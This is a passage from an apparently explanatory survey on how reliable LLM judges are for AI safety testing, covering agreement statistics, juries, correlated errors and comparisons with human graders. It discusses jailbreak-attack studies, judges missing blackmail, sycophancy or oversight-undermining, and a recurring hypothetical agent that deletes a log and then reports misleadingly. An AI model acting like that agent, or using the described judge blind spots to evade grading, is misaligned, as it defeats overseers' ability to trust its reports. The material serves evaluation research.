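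Other disagreements also came from single judges. Command A agreed with the rest on only 59% of verdicts about warnings in advice, because it more readily accepted that a reply had enough of them. When the judges sorted the prompts into safe, dual-use and unsafe, Gemma called 13% of the English advice requests safe, while Llama called more than 80% safe. Average agreement across a panel can hide that a disagreement comes from one judge. If that judge reads the rubric differently, rewriting the criterion may raise a low average, but if all the judges disagree with each other, the criterion may be too vague for any of them to apply.

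### Translations and paraphrases

The same study tested how consistent each judge was across languages. The researchers used Google Translate to translate every prompt and reply into French, Arabic, Farsi, Telugu and Hindi, then compared each judge's verdicts across these five languages and the original. For safety, alpha ranged from 0.37 to 0.80 across judges in the violence group. In the advice group, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.58 for the five judges with a reported value. The study reports no alpha for GPT-4o mini in that group, presumably because all of its verdicts were the same, which makes alpha undefined.

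Again, a high rate of matching verdicts did not guarantee a high alpha. Command A's safety verdicts on advice matched across languages 98.7% of the time, but their alpha was 0.09. Haiku's matched 80.0% of the time, with an alpha of 0.58. Haiku used both labels often, so less agreement would be expected by chance.

GPT-4o mini also wrote ten variants of each advice reply, for example more formal, more cautious or much shorter. The judges' verdicts on whether the reply explained itself stayed the same only 64% to 78% of the time. Some of the changes may have been correct, because a variant cut to one or two sentences contains less explanation than the original, and a more cautious one may contain more of a warning. Some are also ordinary noise, since the judges ran at their default temperatures. Weng and colleagues subtracted this kind of noise in their test of reworded policies, but it can't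 be subtracted here because the judges never graded identical text twice.

The researchers read a sample of Gemini's verdicts in English and Hindi and found that Gemini recognised appropriate content better than it noticed missing content. That would be a serious weakness in a judge of the log-file agent, whose report is true but leaves out what the log contained.

### Panels of five

Some safety tests use several judges. *Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on harmful requests made through combinations of text, images, video and sound. Five judges (Qwen-Max, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3) decided whether each model had understood the request, whether its reply was harmful and whether it had refused. The majority verdict counted unless the judges split 3–2, in which case the decision went to a person.

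The usual measure for such a panel is Fleiss' kappa, which extends kappa to more than two judges. For each transcript, the tester calculates the share of pairs of judges that agree. Five judges form ten pairs. All ten agree in a unanimous vote, six in a 4–1 split and four in a 3–2 split. The average of these shares across transcripts is the observed agreement. To get the chance agreement, the tester squares each label's share of all verdicts and adds the results.

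Suppose five judges grade 100 transcripts. They unanimously pass 80, unanimously flag 10 and flag the other 10 by three votes to two. The observed agreement is 94%. Flags make up 80 of the 500 verdicts, or 16%, so chance agreement is 0.16² + 0.84² = 73.1%, and Fleiss' kappa is 0.78.

Sending split votes to people catches errors only when the judges disagree. If each of five judges were right 90% of the time and their errors were independent, 8% of votes would split 3–2, and the wrong label would win by a larger margin only about once in 2,000 votes. If the judges tend to make the same mistakes, more wrong verdicts will be unanimous, and no person will review them.

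Pan and colleagues also had two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o, check whether generated images and videos matched the harmful phrases they were meant to show. The models agreed on 92.4% of images and 88.7% of videos. The paper gives kappas of 0.78 and 0.71, though its breakdown of the verdicts implies slightly lower values of about 0.71 and 0.66. Models can probably agree more easily on what an image or video contains than on whether a reply is harmful.

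### Separating a strict judge from a noisy one

Low agreement can mean that one judge is stricter than another or that their verdicts vary unpredictably. Suppose three judges score four transcripts for deception:

| Transcript | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 5 | 7 | 3 |
| 3 | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| 4 | 7 | 9 | 5 |

Alpha, computed with squared differences, is 0.22 both for Judges 1 and 2 and for Judges 1 and 3. But Judge 2 always scores two points higher than Judge 1, so the two would agree perfectly if the tester subtracted each judge's average. Doing so would not change the agreement between Judges 1 and 3, whose averages are already equal.

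Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025), in *Skewed Score*, developed a statistical framework at the UK's AI Security Institute that makes this separation on larger and messier data. It assumes that every score comes from a hidden continuous scale, which cutpoints divide into the visible scores. If φ is the position of a transcript on the hidden scale and c_j is the cutpoint above score j, then

log-odds of a score of j or lower = c_j − φ.

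The cutpoints needn't be evenly spaced, so moving from 5 to 6 can take a larger change in behaviour than moving from 9 to 10. This model is called ordered logistic regression. The position φ is a sum of terms, which Dubois and colleagues add step by step:

1. A grader term measures how high or low each judge or person tends to score.
2. A target term measures the differences between the models under test, so the same analysis can compare the models and check the judge.
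3. A term for each combination of grader and target shows whether a judge favours particular models, such as those from its own family.
4. If there are many graders, the model treats the grader terms as draws from two groups, people and language models. It can then estimate the average difference between the groups, and graders with few verdicts borrow information from the rest of their group.
5. An item term measures which test questions tend to get high or low scores, and a term for each combination of grader and item shows whether a grader is unusually strict on particular questions.

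The grader-target and grader-item combinations appear in separate models, but a tester with enough data could include both in one model. At each step, the tester checks whether the new term helps the model predict scores that weren't used to fit it.

A grader term has the largest effect on borderline transcripts. Suppose a transcript is exactly at the cutpoint between 5 and 6 for an average grader, so that grader has a 50% chance of giving it at least a 6. A strict judge with a term of +0.5 would have a 62% chance of doing so, and a lenient judge with a term of −0.5 would have a 38% chance.

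To find out why graders disagree, the tester simulates scores from the fitted model and calculates alpha from them, with a range of uncertainty. The tester then removes the grader terms from the model and repeats the calculation. In the paper's example, alpha was below zero at first and rose substantially after this correction, so most of the disagreement came from differences in strictness. The corrected alpha describes how well the graders would agree if they were equally strict, but their actual scores still differ. With a cut-off of 6, Judge 2 in the table above flags all four transcripts and Judge 1 flags two, unless the tester adjusts the scores or the cut-off.

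The framework can't always distinguish noise from other causes. Judge 3 may have scored at random, or it may reliably be strict on transcripts 1 and 3 and lenient on the others. A term for each grader-item pair can detect the second pattern, but only if the judge has scored several replies to the same question or the same transcript several times. The paper's models also assume the same amount of random variation for every grader, so they estimate how strict each grader is but not how noisy.

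For pairwise choices, the model predicts the log-odds that the grader picks one target's reply over another's. Each pair of targets has its own term, and further terms can capture a grader's preference for longer replies. Separate terms for each pair allow cycles, which Bradley-Terry rules out by assigning each target a single strength. If the terms for A over B, B over C and C over A are all clearly above zero, the verdicts contain a cycle that noise is unlikely to explain. Estimating a term for each pair takes more data than Bradley-Terry, because ten targets have ten strengths but 45 pairs.

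All the data in the paper are simulated, including the ratings from a judge that favours its own model family and another that favours long replies. The pairwise example contains no cycle. The simulations show how the method works, but they aren't evidence about how strict or biased real judges are.

### Why juries often disappoint

A tester can combine several judges in a jury and take the majority verdict. Suppose each of three judges is wrong 20% of the time. If their errors are independent, two or more are wrong with probability 3 × 0.2² × 0.8 + 0.2³ = 10.4%, so the jury makes about half as many errors as a single judge. If all three are wrong on the same transcripts, the jury is wrong 20% of the time, the same as a single judge.

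Real judges fall somewhere in between. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, describe the middle ground with a beta-binomial model. It assumes that some items are harder than others for every member of the jury, and it expresses how far errors coincide as a correlation ρ between 0 and 1. For judges with a 20% error rate, the model gives these rates for the majority verdict:

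| Correlation between errors | Error with 3 judges | Error with 5 judges |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.4% | 5.8% |
| 0.2 | 14.9% | 12.8% |
| 0.5 | 18.4% | 17.9% |
| 0.7 | 19.5% | 19.3% |
| 1 | 20% | 20% |

Most of the benefit is gone by a correlation of 0.5, and adding two more judges then hardly helps.

Yang and colleagues estimated the correlation for juries that queried one judge repeatedly at a temperature of 0.7. They used LLMBar, a set of 419 pairs of general chatbot answers in which the worse answer often looks better. The correlation was between 0.944 and 0.972 for four Qwen3 models with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and between 0.664 and 0.706 for the MiniMax models they tested. Qwen3 1.7B was 46.3% accurate with one vote, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five.

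When the researchers assumed that judges' errors were independent, their predictions of a jury's accuracy were typically off by 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on PandaLM, another set of answer pairs. When they allowed for the correlation between errors, their predictions were off by 0.8 and 0.4 points. They estimated the correlation from the same votes they then predicted, which makes the fit look somewhat better than it would on new data, but the improvement is too large for that to explain all of it.

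High correlations are unsurprising when every juror is the same model, since repeated queries can't correct a judge's bias. Juries of different models also did worse than independent jurors would, which matters more for safety testers. The paper doesn't give a correlation for these mixed juries, so it is unclear how much of the benefit of using a jury remains. All the jurors used the same prompt, and a misleading rubric or similar training could lead different models to the same mistake. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant's jury still favoured apologies when judging safety material, because two of its three members did.

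The same paper tested debate, in which two judges read each other's arguments over several rounds before giving a final verdict. When a weak judge debated a much stronger one, accuracy rose by up to 32 percentage points between the first round and the last. But the best-documented pair, Qwen3 4B and GLM-5.1, reached 89.7% accuracy, no better than the 90.0% GLM-5.1 scored on its own. The software also counted any unreadable first-round verdict as a vote for answer A and did not record how often this happened, so some of the improvement may come from correcting those defaults.

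### Replacing the judge

Developers regularly replace old judges with newer ones. Yang and colleagues also tested the effect of changing only the judge and keeping the answers the same, comparing successively larger Qwen3 models and successive MiniMax releases on four sets of general text. Moving from Qwen3 1.7B to 4B raised accuracy on LLMBar from 46.3% to 61.7% and also helped on a sample of human preferences from Chatbot Arena. None of the other 16 upgrades made a significant difference after a correction for the number of tests. Accuracy never changed by more than 2.2 points between neighbouring MiniMax releases.

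A judge that did better than another on one set of answer pairs did not always do better on the others. Qwen3 32B beat the 1.7B model by more than 20 points on LLMBar but scored slightly lower than it on PandaLM. Each of the three sets had a different top judge. A safety tester therefore can't assume that a judge with a higher score on a general benchmark will grade transcripts better.

Two judges can be equally accurate and still disagree. If each is right on 86% of pairs, they could disagree on as many as 28% of them. If one misses half-disclosures and the other misses false claims about backups, replacing the first with the second will make some models look safer and others more dangerous. A developer that changes judges can have the new judge rescore stored transcripts from the old model, so that the same judge has graded both the old model and the new one.

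### Weighting judges without human labels

A jury doesn't have to give every member an equal vote. *Who can we trust?* (February 2026) proposes a method called BT-σ, which estimates how much to rely on each judge from their pairwise verdicts alone. It extends the Bradley-Terry model with one number for each judge. If items i and j have strengths θᵢ and θⱼ, judge k prefers i with probability

P(i over j) = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − θⱼ)/σₖ).

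A small σₖ means the judge responds strongly to differences in strength, and a large one means the judge's preferences stay close to 50–50 or often conflict with the shared ranking. For two items whose strengths differ by 1, a judge with σₖ = 0.5 picks the stronger one 88% of the time, and a judge with σₖ = 3 picks it 58% of the time. The software estimates the strengths and the σ values together, and judges with a smaller σ have more influence on the ranking. Setting every σ to 1 gives the same result as averaging the judges' probabilities and fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to the averages.

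The researchers tested eight small open-weight judges on news summaries that people had scored. Each judge compared every pair of summaries of an article in both orders, and the researchers averaged the two results to reduce position bias. These are the average rank correlations with the human scores:

| Method | Correlation |
|---|---|
| All judges, average probability of winning | 0.45 |
| All judges, Bradley-Terry on the probabilities | 0.494 |
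| All judges, BT-σ | 0.505 |
| Gemma 2 9B alone, Bradley-Terry on the probabilities | 0.504 |

The weighted jury of eight was no better in practice than its best member, Gemma, and the equally weighted jury was slightly worse. The case for BT-σ is that a tester without human labels wouldn't have known to pick Gemma. The estimated weights gave some indication of which judges were better, since 1/σₖ correlated at 0.72 across the eight judges with how well each judge's ranking matched the human one. On a second dataset, of chatbot replies in conversations, BT-σ raised the average correlation from 0.585 to 0.598.

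*A Judge-Aware Ranking Framework for Evaluating Large Language Models without Ground Truth* (2026) also models differences in reliability between judges, and argues that they affect both the ranking and the estimate of its uncertainty. Neither method has an outside standard of correctness. If most judges on a panel give credit for apologies, the shared ranking will too, and a judge that ignores apologies will look unreliable because it conflicts with that ranking. Claude Haiku 4.5 could have lost influence in the same way for its verdicts on regulated advice. Agreement within the panel doesn't show which verdicts are wrong, so it can't be used to measure how often judges are wrong together.

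## Agreement with human graders

Testers check how often a judge is right by comparing its verdicts with those of people who graded the same material. Published results range from barely better than guessing to almost perfect agreement. Much of this range comes from differences in which items people graded, how specific the rubric was and how common the behaviour was.

### Consistent scores that people don't share

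Repeat consistency limits how closely a judge can match people, but it doesn't guarantee any match. Suppose a judge's repeated scores correlate with each other at r_J, and two people's scores correlate at r_H. If their random errors are independent, the judge's correlation with one person can't exceed

√(r_J × r_H).

A judge with an r_J of 0.5 could reach a correlation of at most 0.71 with human graders, even if the graders agreed perfectly with each other. If the judge gave each transcript the same score every time, the limit would rise to 1, but the actual correlation could still be zero.

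Tiwari (2026), in *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, tested two small open-weight judges that fell far below this limit. Each judge scored 300 answers to general questions from 0 to 100, three times per answer, and nine people scored the same answers:

| Judge | Same score all three times | Correlation with people | Average error | Average score compared with people's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
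| LLaMA-3-8B | 97.3% | 0.275 | 27.7 points | 23.0 points higher |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 92.3% | 0.340 | 18.6 points | 9.5 points higher |

LLaMA was the more consistent judge but was further from the human scores on every measure. More repeats would hardly have helped either judge, because nearly all of their scores were already identical across repeats. Subtracting 23 points from LLaMA's scores would offset its tendency to score higher than the human graders but would not improve its weak correlation with their scores. The two judges' scores correlated more closely with each other (0.531) than either judge's did with the human scores.

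The human graders were unusually consistent, with an average correlation of 0.967 between pairs, so disagreement among them can't explain the gap. But the answers came from a 124-million-parameter version of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards, and newer models have replaced both judges. The result is therefore weak evidence of how often a consistent judge is wrong in safety grading.

### A Coin Flip for Safety

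The lowest agreement on safety material comes from *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), a March preprint also on the programme of the machine-learning conference ICML. The researchers sent 100 requests from HarmBench, a public collection of harmful requests, to four open-weight target models: Gemma 3 1B, Llama 3.1 8B, a 27-billion-parameter Gemma and Qwen3 32B. They sent the requests both unaltered and altered by four kinds of automated attack meant to get past a model's refusal.

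People rated 6,642 of the replies on a scale from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted ratings of 3 or more as harmful. The raters judged whether the model had tried to comply, so a reply with incorrect instructions could still count as harmful. The researchers labelled 2,370 replies themselves and hired labellers for the other 4,272. When the researchers reviewed 90 of the hired labellers' assignments, they agreed with 95% of the labels.

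The four judges, Aegis-Guard, HarmBench's own classifier, JailJudge and Llama Guard 3, were all trained to detect harmful text. For the main accuracy tests, the researchers selected 2,746 replies so that half of those from each combination of target and attack were harmful, which meant guessing would be right 50% of the time. The judges' average accuracy was 57% according to one passage and 53% according to another.

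Accuracy depended on the combination of attack and target model. On replies to plain requests, HarmBench's classifier was right as little as 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B but up to 58% for the larger Gemma. Llama's replies to plain requests were among its hardest to judge, so an attack doesn't always make grading harder. Replies from the smaller targets were slightly harder to judge on average, and accuracy varied with the subject of the request.

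Changing the judges' cut-offs would not have solved the problem. The researchers tested this with AUROC, the chance that a judge gives a random harmful reply a higher score than a random harmless one. Random guessing would score 0.5. On Llama's replies, JailJudge's AUROC ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the attack. Averaging several judges' scores did not produce a clear relationship with the human ratings either.

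### Which replies the people graded

The researchers first scored the replies with another judge, StrongREJECT, and showed human graders only those it classified as harmful. They did this because most attacks fail, and labelling thousands of plain refusals would have used up their budget. The filter also removed most of the easy cases, which any judge would probably get right.

An invented example shows how much this can matter. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 replies are harmful, and judges A and B each catch 90 of them and wrongly flag 90 of the 900 harmless ones. Each judge is right on 90% of the replies. Now suppose people label only the 180 replies that A flagged. Judge B also flagged 81 of the 90 harmful ones, but it repeated 63 of A's 90 false alarms:

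| Replies | Judge B is right on | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 | 900 | 90% |
| The 180 that A flagged | 81 harmful and 27 harmless | 60% |

A judge with 90% accuracy overall can therefore perform close to chance on replies that a similar judge has flagged. Keeping only flagged replies also lowers AUROC, because the harmless replies that remain are the ones another judge misclassified as harmful. Balancing the set changes how a judge's error rates on harmful and harmless replies combine into overall accuracy, but doesn't change the rates themselves.

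The preprint also appears to swap two percentages. It gives the 1,437 harmful replies as "78%" of the set and the 5,205 harmless ones as "22%", but the counts give 22% harmful and 78% harmless. The counts fit the statement that there were fewer replies at each higher level of harm, but not the researchers' description of the set as relatively balanced. If the counts are right, people rejected nearly four in five of StrongREJECT's flags.

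The filter doesn't account for this result, but StrongREJECT could produce it while misclassifying far fewer than four in five replies. One of the attacks tries up to 10,000 variations of a request. A judge that wrongly flags only 0.5% of harmless replies would still raise 50 false alarms in 10,000 of them.

The four judges also date from 2024, and unlike Petri's judge, none is a current general-purpose model working from a detailed rubric. The researchers excluded proprietary models, partly because submitting harmful material often got accounts suspended. Some disagreements may come from different definitions of harm, since a judge trained to look for usable instructions might rate as safe a failed attempt to comply that the human raters counted as harmful.

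The paper's claim that judges perform only slightly better than a coin flip therefore applies to older classifiers re-examining another judge's flags. This situation is still realistic, because an attack that searches for replies a judge will flag filters them in the same way. A tester who checks those flags with a second, similar judge may learn very little.

### Unanimous judges that were wrong

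To test whether agreement between judges indicates accuracy, the researchers defined a Judge Concordance score. If a share p of the judges call a reply harmful, the score is

S = 1 − H(p).

H is the entropy from the section on repeated queries, applied to different judges instead of repeated verdicts. With four judges, a unanimous vote scores 1, a 3–1 split scores 0.19 and a 2–2 split scores 0. A unanimous vote gets the same score whether the judges call the reply harmful or harmless.

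A high average concordance score across the replies to a request did not reliably mean that the judges were accurate. On several requests, the judges were nearly unanimous but usually disagreed with the human labels.

The filter probably contributed to this. If the four judges share StrongREJECT's weaknesses, they will tend to repeat its false alarms together. A further test supports the idea that they share weaknesses. One judge was right on only 17% of the replies that the other three all got wrong. If the judges' errors were independent, its accuracy on those replies should have been close to its overall accuracy.

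The researchers suggest using low concordance to find ambiguous replies for people to examine, though this would miss errors that all the judges share.

Two test sets, ReliableBench and JudgeStressTest, were also built from these results. ReliableBench keeps the 41 requests on which the judges were most accurate, which raises their average accuracy to 70%. A tester who uses it gets more trustworthy grades but learns less about the kinds of harm that are difficult to judge. JudgeStressTest contains 971 replies on which at most one of the four judges was right.

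### Attack success after removing false alarms

Researchers usually count an attack as successful if a judge flags any of the replies it produces, so an attack that makes thousands of attempts can appear successful because of false alarms alone. One group of researchers corrected for this by multiplying each success rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that people confirmed. In one comparison, the correction moved the attack that relies on mass sampling from the highest success rate to the lowest.

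This correction is rough because it doesn't account for harmful replies that the judge missed, and it treats each success as if it depended on one flag. If 22% of flags are right, ten independent flags have a 92% chance of including at least one real success. Flags on similar replies are unlikely to be independent, so the true figure would be lower. The researchers recommend collecting several flagged replies per request instead of stopping at the first.

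They also found that replies did not become consistently more harmful as an attack continued to refine its prompts. If a judge's scores did rise in another test, the tester would need human labels to tell whether the replies had become more harmful or the attack was only producing more of what the judge flags.

### Bloom and SecRespond

*Bloom* (Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that generates many test scenarios for one behaviour. A judge model then gives a score from 1 to 10 for how strongly the behaviour appears. The paper compared 11 judge models with human labels on 40 transcripts covering 12 behaviours, including blackmail, sycophancy and undermining oversight. Claude Opus 4.1's scores had the highest rank correlation with the human scores, at 0.86, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5's at 0.75.

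These transcripts resemble Petri's much more than the replies in the coin-flip study do. But there are only 40 of them, with three or four per behaviour, and the 95% interval for a correlation of 0.86 is roughly 0.74 to 0.93. The developers labelled the transcripts themselves. They had already refined the judge's prompts using errors made by Opus 4.1 and Sonnet 4.5, and they acknowledge that this probably helped those two models. They also chose transcripts from across the whole range of scores, which tends to raise a correlation.

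Some of the closest agreement comes from a test of skill. In *SecRespond*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents the disk of a hacked server and had them report on what had happened and how to repair it. Security experts had broken each case into checkpoints, such as finding a particular hidden file, with criteria for what counted as evidence. Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 Pro each scored every checkpoint, and the researchers averaged their scores.

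A security expert who couldn't see the judges' scores graded 60 checkpoints, with ten agent runs for each. The weighted kappa between the expert and the judges was 0.94, and 98% of the scores were within one point. The scales ran only from 0 to 3 and from 0 to 2, so being within one point is an easy standard. Two graders picking scores at random would meet it 62.5% of the time on the longer scale and 78% on the shorter one.

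The kappa is still very high, but the judges had something close to an answer key. Deciding whether a report identifies a known file is easier than deciding whether an agent meant to deceive someone. The study also used only one expert, so it can't show whether a second would have graded the same way.

*The Helpful Agent Problem* (2026) provides similar evidence from agent transcripts. Two of its authors labelled 50 tasks from the raw transcripts, recording facts such as whether an agent had carried out a request, approved it or refused. They settled their disagreements without looking at the judge's labels, which matched their final labels in 92% to 98% of cases (kappa 0.83 to 0.97). Agent transcripts are therefore not always hard to grade, at least when graders are asked what happened.

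### ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) tested agents in November 2026 on everyday tasks such as choosing a restaurant or planning a trip. Each task's rubric consists of short true-or-false criteria, some about whether the work is correct and others about whether the agent avoided a harmful or prohibited step. The judge was GPT-6.1 Sol, which is much newer than the judges in most of the studies described so far.

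People graded a sample of the judge's decisions without seeing its verdicts. For 278 decisions with a human reference label, the judge agreed 89.9% of the time, with a kappa of 0.75. The published counts make it possible to separate the two kinds of criteria:

| Criteria | Passes that people confirmed | Fails that people confirmed | Agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 105 of 114 | 54 of 63 | 89.8% | 0.78 |
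| Safety | 81 of 84 | 10 of 17 | 90.1% | 0.61 |
| All | 186 of 198 | 64 of 80 | 89.9% | 0.75 |

Agreement was almost the same for correctness and safety, but human graders confirmed 86% of the judge's fail verdicts on correctness and only 59% on safety. A safety tester would care most about the safety fails, but the sample had only 17 of them, so the 95% interval for the 59% runs from 36% to 78%.

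The sample also contained more failures than a typical set of verdicts would, because the researchers chose decisions partly by the judge's verdict. Across all the runs, the judge passed 94.0% of individual safety criteria. If the sample's error rates held there, 1,000 safety criteria would look like this:

| Judge's verdict | Number | People would call it a fail |
|---|---|---|
| Fail | 60 | about 35 |
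| Pass | 940 | about 34 |

The judge would then find only about half of the failures that people would. Its overall failure rate would still be close to the human one, 6.0% against 6.9%, because the false alarms and missed failures would roughly cancel out. The estimate of 34 missed failures is based on three passes that people overturned, and the true number could be from about 11 to 94.

Some safety criteria in ShellBench also measured completeness. One required a plan to keep a child's school pickup covered, so an answer that didn't mention the pickup would fail. Koc and colleagues report that an answer could fail because of an omission on six of the ten most-failed safety criteria among the tasks they plan to release. Even perfect agreement between a model judge and a person on such a criterion wouldn't show whether an agent had done anything dangerous.

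A judge that agrees with human graders on single criteria can still misgrade whole tasks, because an agent has to meet every criterion to pass. If a judge wrongly fails 3% of the criteria that a good submission meets, and its errors are independent, it will fail 22% of good submissions on tasks with eight criteria. In a separate check, the judge graded the same 40 submissions repeatedly and gave 6 of them both a pass and a fail.

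### Samples, rubrics and base rates

These results are hard to rank against one another because the researchers asked different questions about different kinds of samples:

| Study | What people graded | How the sample was chosen | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *A Coin Flip for Safety* | Whether a reply complied with a harmful request | Another judge had flagged every reply; half were harmful | 53% or 57% accuracy |
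| Gupta and colleagues | How strongly a behaviour appeared, from 1 to 10 | 40 transcripts from across the scale | Rank correlation of 0.86 |
| Koc and colleagues | Whether an agent's work met one criterion | By type of criterion and judge's verdict | 89.9% agreement, kappa of 0.75 |
| Wang and colleagues | How fully a report met a checkpoint | Random checkpoints from all ten cases | Weighted kappa of 0.94 |

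The choice of statistic also affects measured agreement. The weighted kappa in SecRespond treats a disagreement between scores of 2 and 3 as one ninth as serious as one between 0 and 3. In *IndicSafe* (2026), which used GPT-4o to judge safety in South Asian languages, weighting raised the average kappa between the judge and people from 0.64 to 0.67 without changing any labels. For misinformation, it raised kappa from 0.59 to 0.71. Unweighted kappa ranged from 0.56 for ambiguous prompts to 0.71 for harmful instructions.

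Base rates can even cause kappa and raw agreement to rank pairs of graders in opposite orders. In *MHSafeEval* (2026), a judge and two annotators decided whether counselling replies from a language model were harmful. The judge agreed with one annotator on 86.8% of replies (kappa 0.33) and with the other on 80.0% (kappa 0.39).

The published figures imply that the annotator with the higher agreement called 82 of 91 replies harmful. The judge flagged 75 of those 82, which supports the researchers' description of it as strongly aligned with the annotators. But it also flagged 5 of the 9 replies that the annotator considered harmless.

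### Errors near the cut-off

A correlation can be perfect even when a judge misses half of the transcripts that people would flag. Suppose people and a judge score eight transcripts for deception:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| Judge | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 8 | 9 |

The human graders and the judge put the transcripts in the same order, so the rank correlation is 1. But with a cut-off of 7, the human graders flag four transcripts and the judge flags two.

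Bloom reports the share of transcripts that score at least 7, so this problem applies to it directly. When Gupta and colleagues grouped the scores into low (1–3), medium (4–6) and high (7–10), Opus 4.1 agreed with people most consistently in the low and high groups. This result supports using Opus 4.1 to find clear cases, but it gives less assurance when comparing two models whose scores are mostly around 6 and 7.

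A correlation also depends on how varied the transcripts are. If a judge's random errors have a standard deviation of 1.5 points and the true scores have a standard deviation of 3, the judge's correlation with the true scores will be 0.89. With the same errors, the correlation will be only 0.55 in a release test where most transcripts are mild and the true scores have a standard deviation of 1.

*Emergent Misalignment Needs a Reproducible Judge*, a post about models that become broadly misaligned after narrow training, recommends showing how the measured rate changes with the cut-off instead of reporting a single rate. It also suggests that people check only transcripts that fall near the cut-off or divide the judges. This saves labour, but people would miss confident, unanimous errors like those in the coin-flip study.

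### Long agent transcripts

Anthropic described the conversations in its automated audits of OpenAI's models as "novella-length". In a transcript that long, the evidence may be in only a few messages. In the log-file example, the agent deletes the log in message 14, which makes the report in message 19 misleading. A judge who considered only one of these messages could find it harmless.

*OSWorld-Pro* (2026) examines a similar problem in agents that operate a computer. Runs can last hundreds of steps, and the meaning of each step depends on the earlier ones. The judge labels every step with the part of the task the agent was working on and whether it made progress. Comparing these labels with human ones can show where a judge lost track, whereas a single label for the whole run might be right by luck. The study concerns progress on tasks, so it doesn't show how often judges miss a harmful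 step.

Longer transcripts can also cause more false alarms. If a judge flags a transcript whenever any step looks suspicious, and it wrongly suspects 0.1% of harmless steps, it will flag 39% of honest transcripts with 500 steps. This figure assumes that errors are independent, but even if they tend to occur together, a low error rate per step doesn't imply a low error rate per transcript.

A judge may also lack information it needs. ShellBench's judge mainly examines the files an agent created or changed, and for nearly all tasks it grades the final state of the workspace. This is a good way to check a finished document, but a harmful action may leave no trace in the files. In the log-file example, a judge that saw only the server's final state would have no record of what the deleted log contained.

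A judge that receives a full transcript may still receive only part of the background. The prompt in *JEV as a Judge for Agent Trace Security* (2026) includes the full record of an agent's actions but limits the separate context, such as documents and their sources, to 8,000 characters. It also includes a warning that an empty evidence log means only that an earlier screening step found nothing, so the judge should check the whole record itself.

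A judge model and human graders can agree on a wrong verdict when both lack the same information. For *MM-ToolSandBox* (2026), three experts labelled 100 agent runs using exactly what the judge received, including the changes to a database. This is the fair way to test whether the judge interprets the evidence as people do, but it may miss errors that arise because the database omits something important. To detect those errors, some people need to investigate with full access.

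Summaries can remove evidence before grading begins. Suppose a model summarizes the log-file transcript and has an 80% chance of keeping message 14 and the same chance of keeping message 19. If the chances are independent, the summary includes both messages only 64% of the time, and otherwise even a perfect judge may miss the deception. Bloom's main judge reads the transcripts, but a second model, the meta-judge, writes the overall report from the judge's scores and summaries. An error in a summary can therefore appear in the report even if the transcript contains evidence against it.

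In a limited test of the meta-judge, Gupta and colleagues changed how varied a set of scenarios was, and the meta-judge's ratings of variety changed accordingly. They did not test whether the summaries had left out an important action. They also read the transcripts on which Opus 4.1 and people disagreed strongly, and found no systematic error. Some of these transcripts were highly technical, and others involved borderline behaviour. These are plausible explanations for the disagreements, but a sample of 40 contains too few large disagreements to rule out a systematic error.

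Agreement can be high even on longer interactions. In *DailySafe* (2026), Claude Opus 5.5 matched human safety verdicts on 269 of 300 randomly chosen multi-turn interactions (89.7%). The researchers reviewed each disagreement before settling the human labels, so Claude's verdicts may have influenced some of those labels. None of these figures isolates the effect of length. To measure it, a researcher would need to place the same harmful action in short and long transcripts.

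### Disagreement among people

Human graders also make mistakes and disagree with one another, which limits how well any judge can score against their labels. In *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026), pairs of annotators decided whether an agent had stayed within its authority during complete four-turn runs. They agreed on 128 of 160 runs (80.0%). The judge, GPT-5.4, matched individual annotators 78.1% of the time.

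The annotators disagreed on 32 runs, and any verdict on those runs would match exactly one of them. So no judge could have matched individual annotators more than 90% of the time on average. On the 128 runs where the annotators agreed, GPT-5.4 matched them 85.2% of the time. This is a fairer measure of clear errors, but it leaves out the runs people found hardest.

People tend to disagree more when researchers select difficult cases. For *Paved with True Intents* (2026), annotators labelled prompts that an existing safety classifier had misclassified, and the kappa between them was 0.55. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), where graders decided whether a reply contained one specified violation, the kappa was 0.76 between people and 0.71 between people and the judge. The narrower question probably increased agreement, although the material was also different.

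A judge can agree with people more closely than people agree with each other. In *Chain of Risk* (2026), scores for the severity of harm in final replies correlated at 0.78 between people and at 0.82 between judges and people. This doesn't mean that the judges were better graders, because comparing two people includes the random errors of both, while a consistent judge adds little random error of its own. By the formula at the start of this section, a perfectly consistent judge could reach a correlation of up to √0.78, or 0.88, with one person.

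Human graders can also be wrong when they disagree with a model judge. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gave three language models detailed definitions of different kinds of harm. In all three categories tested, the models reached unanimous verdicts on HarmBench conversations more often than three people did. The researchers then examined 91 cases where most of the models disagreed with most of the people about a user's intent. They found two recurring types of human error, one of which was reacting to the surface of a conversation that only sounded harmful.

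The researchers acknowledge that better training might have prevented some of those mistakes. Unanimity among the models is also weak evidence that they were right, as the coin-flip study showed. But the people who check a judge can misread a rubric, get tired or lack technical knowledge.

Human graders sometimes disagree even though none of them has made a mistake. If careful readers are evenly split over whether the log-file agent was deceptive or its report was technically honest, the majority label will depend on which of them do the grading. A judge that calls the agent deceptive on every query would then be counted as right with one group of graders and wrong with another.

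## Auditing a judge, step by step

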